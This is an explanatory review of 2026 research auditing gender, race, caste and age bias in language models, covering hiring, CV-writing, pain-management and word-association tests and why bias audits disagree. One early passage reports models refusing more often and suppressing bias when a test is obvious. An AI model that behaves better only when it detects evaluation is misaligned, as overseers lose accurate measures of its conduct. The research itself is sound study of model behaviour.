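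In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the AI security company Enkrypt AI tested seven newer models with about 45,000 prompts. Their seven tasks covered gender, race, caste and six other characteristics. The stereotype score is the share of prompts, excluding refusals, in which the model made the stereotyped choice. A score of 0.5 is neutral. The table shows the average over all seven models for three of the tasks.

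| Task | Type | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which of two people should lead or receive something | Direct | 0.98 |
| Judging which of two situations is more plausible | Direct | 0.54 |
| Completing a sentence about a person | Indirect | 0.82 |

Kumar and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that safety training suppresses bias on obvious tests and leaves it in place elsewhere. The two direct tasks gave very different scores, and the score for the indirect task fell between them. The largest gap they report, 0.43, is also in the opposite direction from the one their conclusion implies. GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.00 when it made decisions and 0.57 when it completed sentences.

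The refusals fit the paper's conclusion better. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the decision prompts but only 1.6% of the sentence prompts, so it was more cautious when the test was obvious. Models were also more willing to flatter a privileged group than to insult a marginalised one. They rarely refused prompts about caste, but did so more often when the description was negative, such as "polluted" (8.7%), than when it was positive, such as "pure" (1.0%). For gender, the figures were 3.7% and 0.3%.

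Researchers also run indirect tests on AI agents, which make choices on a user's behalf. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, genders and political views and choose between two reasonable actions in everyday situations. In one, the model was more likely to set off an outdoor siren on meeting a stranger when it played a female character than when it played a male one.

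They found a significant difference in 506 of 804 combinations of an activity and a characteristic. Because they searched for such bias, and replaced a scenario up to three times if it showed no difference, this isn't an estimate of how common the bias is. But chance could account for only about 150 of the cases, since four attempts at the usual 5% threshold give a false alarm at most 19% of the time. Some of the differences may be realistic. If women are warier of strangers on average, a simulation of many women should reflect that, but an agent that assumed it about its own user would be stereotyping her.

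### Younger women in ChatGPT's CVs

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied an age bias that a count of men and women would miss. They analysed about 1.4 million pictures and videos from sites including Google, YouTube and the film database IMDb, and found that the women in them were consistently younger than the men. The difference was in actual age as well as appearance. In photographs of celebrities whose ages were known, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia.

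They also examined nine language models, mainly through their word vectors. In GPT-2 Large, they measured how strongly 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", leaned towards male or female and towards old or young. The correlation between the two was 0.87, so words that leaned male also tended to lean old. The other eight models showed the same pattern. Because the correlation compares different roles, it doesn't show that a model associates women with younger ages than men in the same role.

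In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write nearly 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations. Most of the prompts gave the applicant a male or female name, and the researchers matched the two sets of names for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The women in the CVs were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. When the prompt left the gender open, the age gap was 1.3 years.

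ChatGPT then scored the CVs from 1 to 100. It gave older applicants higher scores, and age helped men more than women, but ten extra years raised a man's score by only about 0.4 points more than a woman's. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

US census data since 2009 show no clear age difference between men and women in the workforce, so ChatGPT wasn't just reproducing facts about workers overall. But the figures that include both age and gender cover five broad industries rather than individual occupations. Women would be younger than men in a profession they entered in large numbers only recently, so the age gap could be accurate for some of the 54 jobs.

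Guilbeault and colleagues expected ChatGPT to show this bias because it learned from internet text, which is a plausible explanation. GPT-2 Large had no post-training, so ordinary web text is enough to teach a model that roles associated with women are also associated with youth. The images and videos show that the same pattern is common online.

These results don't show where GPT-4o mini learned to portray women as younger. OpenAI hasn't released the model's training data, so nobody outside the company can check the ages of the women in it. Guilbeault and colleagues also had no base model to compare with the assistant, so they couldn't rule out post-training as the source. The example answers used in post-training might have included younger women, or the people rating answers might have preferred ones that did. The researchers leave the mechanism to future work.

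### Audits that favour women or find no difference

Several hiring audits found bias in the opposite direction. The models tested by Karvonen and Marks recommended interviews for more women than men, and five models favoured women when judging Japanese résumés. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, describe another audit that used about 750,000 prompts, in which models' hiring and salary recommendations favoured white-sounding female names.

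Researchers who audited language models' hiring, lending and medical decisions chose their 36 comparisons in advance. None of the differences remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Whether a model rated the applicants or ranked them mattered about as much as the applicants' names did.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the model. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. In one experiment, each model invented a writer for childish sentences about, for example, a favourite doll or action figure. Mistral Small 4 went against the stereotype for 39% of the masculine sentences and 16% of the feminine ones. Qwen3.6 did so for none of the masculine sentences and 25% of the feminine ones. Five of the ten models showed no significant difference between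 masculine and feminine sentences.

In the second experiment, the models rated how acceptable it would be, from 1 to 7, to abuse or torture someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5's average was 6.10 for abusing a man and 1.04 for abusing a woman. Llama 4 Scout always answered 1 and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7, so neither showed gender bias, although they gave opposite answers.

Eight of the ten models had a significant gender difference in at least one experiment. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's result on the childish sentences was no longer significant once Bolzoni and Capraro left out three pairs that stated the writer's gender. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a five-point gap on a seven-point scale.

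Young and Matthews's own audit, from November 2026, found no measurable disparity. They gave 17 models, some in several configurations, descriptions of patients in pain. The patients were men and women from four racial groups, identified either by a label or only by a name. For each case, the researchers compared the answer for each combination of race and sex with the answer for a white man. In the main study, none of the 1,386 differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. No difference in the pain rating exceeded one point on a ten-point scale.

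The result for opioids was less certain. In an earlier part of the work, with four models and six cases, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a patient was offered a strong opioid. Differences that large could matter a great deal to patients. In this part, changing the patient's race or sex altered the opioid decision about as often as running the same prompt again did.

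Doctors do treat patients differently. In one cited emergency-department study, 45% of women received an opioid compared with 56% of men, although the two groups reported similar pain. GPT-2 and GPT-3 also recommended different treatment depending on a patient's race and gender. The newer models could have learned this pattern from text but didn't reproduce it here. Post-training may have removed it, or the newer models may rely more on the medical details. All the answers had to follow one fixed format, so the models might behave differently in a conversation.

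Word-association tests on medical topics give a very different result. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports an average score of 0.38 across several models, and 0.40 for gender. The two results are compatible because a description of a broken leg gives a model plenty of evidence about pain, so a name has little effect, while a word-association test provides almost nothing except the name. The study also found more bias in larger models, with 0.45 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.22 for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. But a weak model that pairs many words at random will score close to zero whatever stereotypes it has learned.

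### Overcorrection

A developer who tries to remove a bias can push a model past neutral. The best-known case is Google's Gemini image generator, which in February 2024 produced pictures of people of colour as Nazi soldiers. Google paused the generation of images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The same tuning would have worked well for a picture of a group of engineers.

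A preference for women in hiring could have a similar origin. In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) tried to find when OpenAI's models began to favour women. They collected 450,000 completions of phrases such as "Women can" and "Men can" from 15 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-5. In GPT-2 and GPT-3, the text about men was slightly more positive, by at most 0.10 standard deviations. In GPT-4 and GPT-5, the text about women was more positive, by 0.31 to 0.57 standard deviations. Topics involving sexual violence were common in GPT-2's text about women but had disappeared by GPT-4.

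Wyer and colleagues interpret the reversal as overcorrection. They also argue that later models still discriminate in ways that toxicity tests miss. Their main example is that GPT-5 mentioned breast cancer in 7% of its completions about men and in none of those about women. This is weak evidence of discrimination, because people often ask whether men can get breast cancer but rarely write that women can. A model that learned from such text would mention breast cancer more often after "Men can" than after "Women can".

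A model can favour women overall and still stereotype. *Generating the Modal Worker* had four models write over 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, with no instruction to balance them. The models mostly gave each occupation one dominant gender. If half the jobs come out all female and half all male, the overall count looks balanced even though the model has greatly exaggerated the differences between jobs. Post-training similarly added women to Olmo 3's stories but largely kept the old ranking of jobs.

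### Ten tests that disagree about ten models

If every audit measured the same thing, a model with more bias on one test should usually have more on the others. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* by running ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten leading models. Two of the tests were too direct to be of much use. On a version of BBQ, for example, nearly all the models answered "unknown" nearly every time.

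The other eight all detected bias, but in different directions. The next table shows the five with the clearest direction, with two models' scores. Positive scores favour men or fit a stereotype, and negative scores favour women.

| What the model does | Average | GPT-5.2 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes an invented person | +0.57 | +0.16 | +0.75 |
| Works out whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 | +0.11 | +0.83 |
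| Rates opinions about work | +0.19 | +0.24 | +0.13 |
| Picks one of two equal candidates | −0.37 | −0.62 | 0.00 |
| Agrees or disagrees with pairs of mirrored statements | −0.38 | −0.32 | −0.55 |

Of the ten models, GPT-5.2 was the least biased when describing people and Mistral Large was the most biased. When choosing between candidates, Mistral Large chose men and women equally often, while GPT-5.2 strongly favoured women. A company that bought a model based on one of these tests could easily pick the worst one on the other.

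Guey and colleagues compared the rankings from all eight tests using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when rankings are identical and close to 0 when they show no agreement. The result was 0.07. Random rankings would average 0.12, so the tests agreed no better than chance.

The tests may disagree with each other because leading models are now too similar to rank. The tests were also short, with 12 to 40 questions each, and real differences between models accounted for at most 12% of the variation in scores on any test. Guey and colleagues therefore added six older or smaller models that differed more. Several tests became more consistent with themselves, as expected if the similarity of the leading models had been hiding real differences. But the tests still didn't agree with each other, even when they ranked only those six, which suggests that they measure different things.

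The five tests in the table show what some of those things might be. Models followed stereotypes when they wrote freely or worked out a pronoun, but tended to favour women when they had to pick a person. The test that asked them to choose between candidates had no neutral option. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose from names alone, which is arguably the right response, but it meant the researchers could not score that model.

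The study by Guey and colleagues has some weaknesses. They rebuilt all ten tests rather than running the original versions. They also designed the two tests that most favoured women, one in earlier work and the other, a hiring test, for this study. Because they ranked only nine models, they could rule out strong agreement between the tests but not weak agreement. They estimate that ranking similar models reliably would take about 38 questions instead of 12 on the hiring test, and about 1,000 instead of 32 on the test with mirrored statements.

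### Why an audit can't locate the cause

An audit examines only the end result of a long process. When ChatGPT makes a woman younger in a CV, the bias could come from the corpus, the example answers, the people who rated its answers, or hidden instructions that the app adds to the user's prompt, and the CV would look the same in every case.

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this kind of evidence about where bias comes from. Guilbeault and colleagues suspect the training text. Bolzoni and Capraro describe a 2024 study in which GPT models attributed masculine sentences to girls far more often than feminine ones to boys, which the study explained as a result of fine-tuning. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither team had access to the data needed to test them.

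The dialect results have at least two possible causes. Haq and Saldías cite one study in which African American Language made up no more than 0.18% of the documents in major training corpora, partly because filters remove it, and another in which the reward models used in preference training tended to give it lower scores. Either could lead a model to judge speakers of the dialect harshly, and both could easily affect the same model.

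Comparing a company's older and newer models doesn't isolate the effect of training data, because corpus, size and post-training usually change together. The reversal that Wyer and colleagues found at GPT-4 could have come from any of these changes. The task also changed, because GPT-2 continues a phrase such as "Men can", while GPT-5 may treat it as an unclear question and offer possible meanings.

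The prompt is the only cause an outsider can test, by changing the instructions while keeping the model the same. GPT-5 wrote about different topics when Wyer and colleagues added context to its system prompt. Bolzoni and Capraro tested nine of their ten models through ordinary apps, which is how most people use them, but the apps may have added instructions the researchers couldn't see.

Researchers need both the base model and the assistant to separate the effects of the corpus from those of post-training. Gadhia and colleagues had both for Olmo 3. Researchers also need the corpus itself to trace a bias to particular text.
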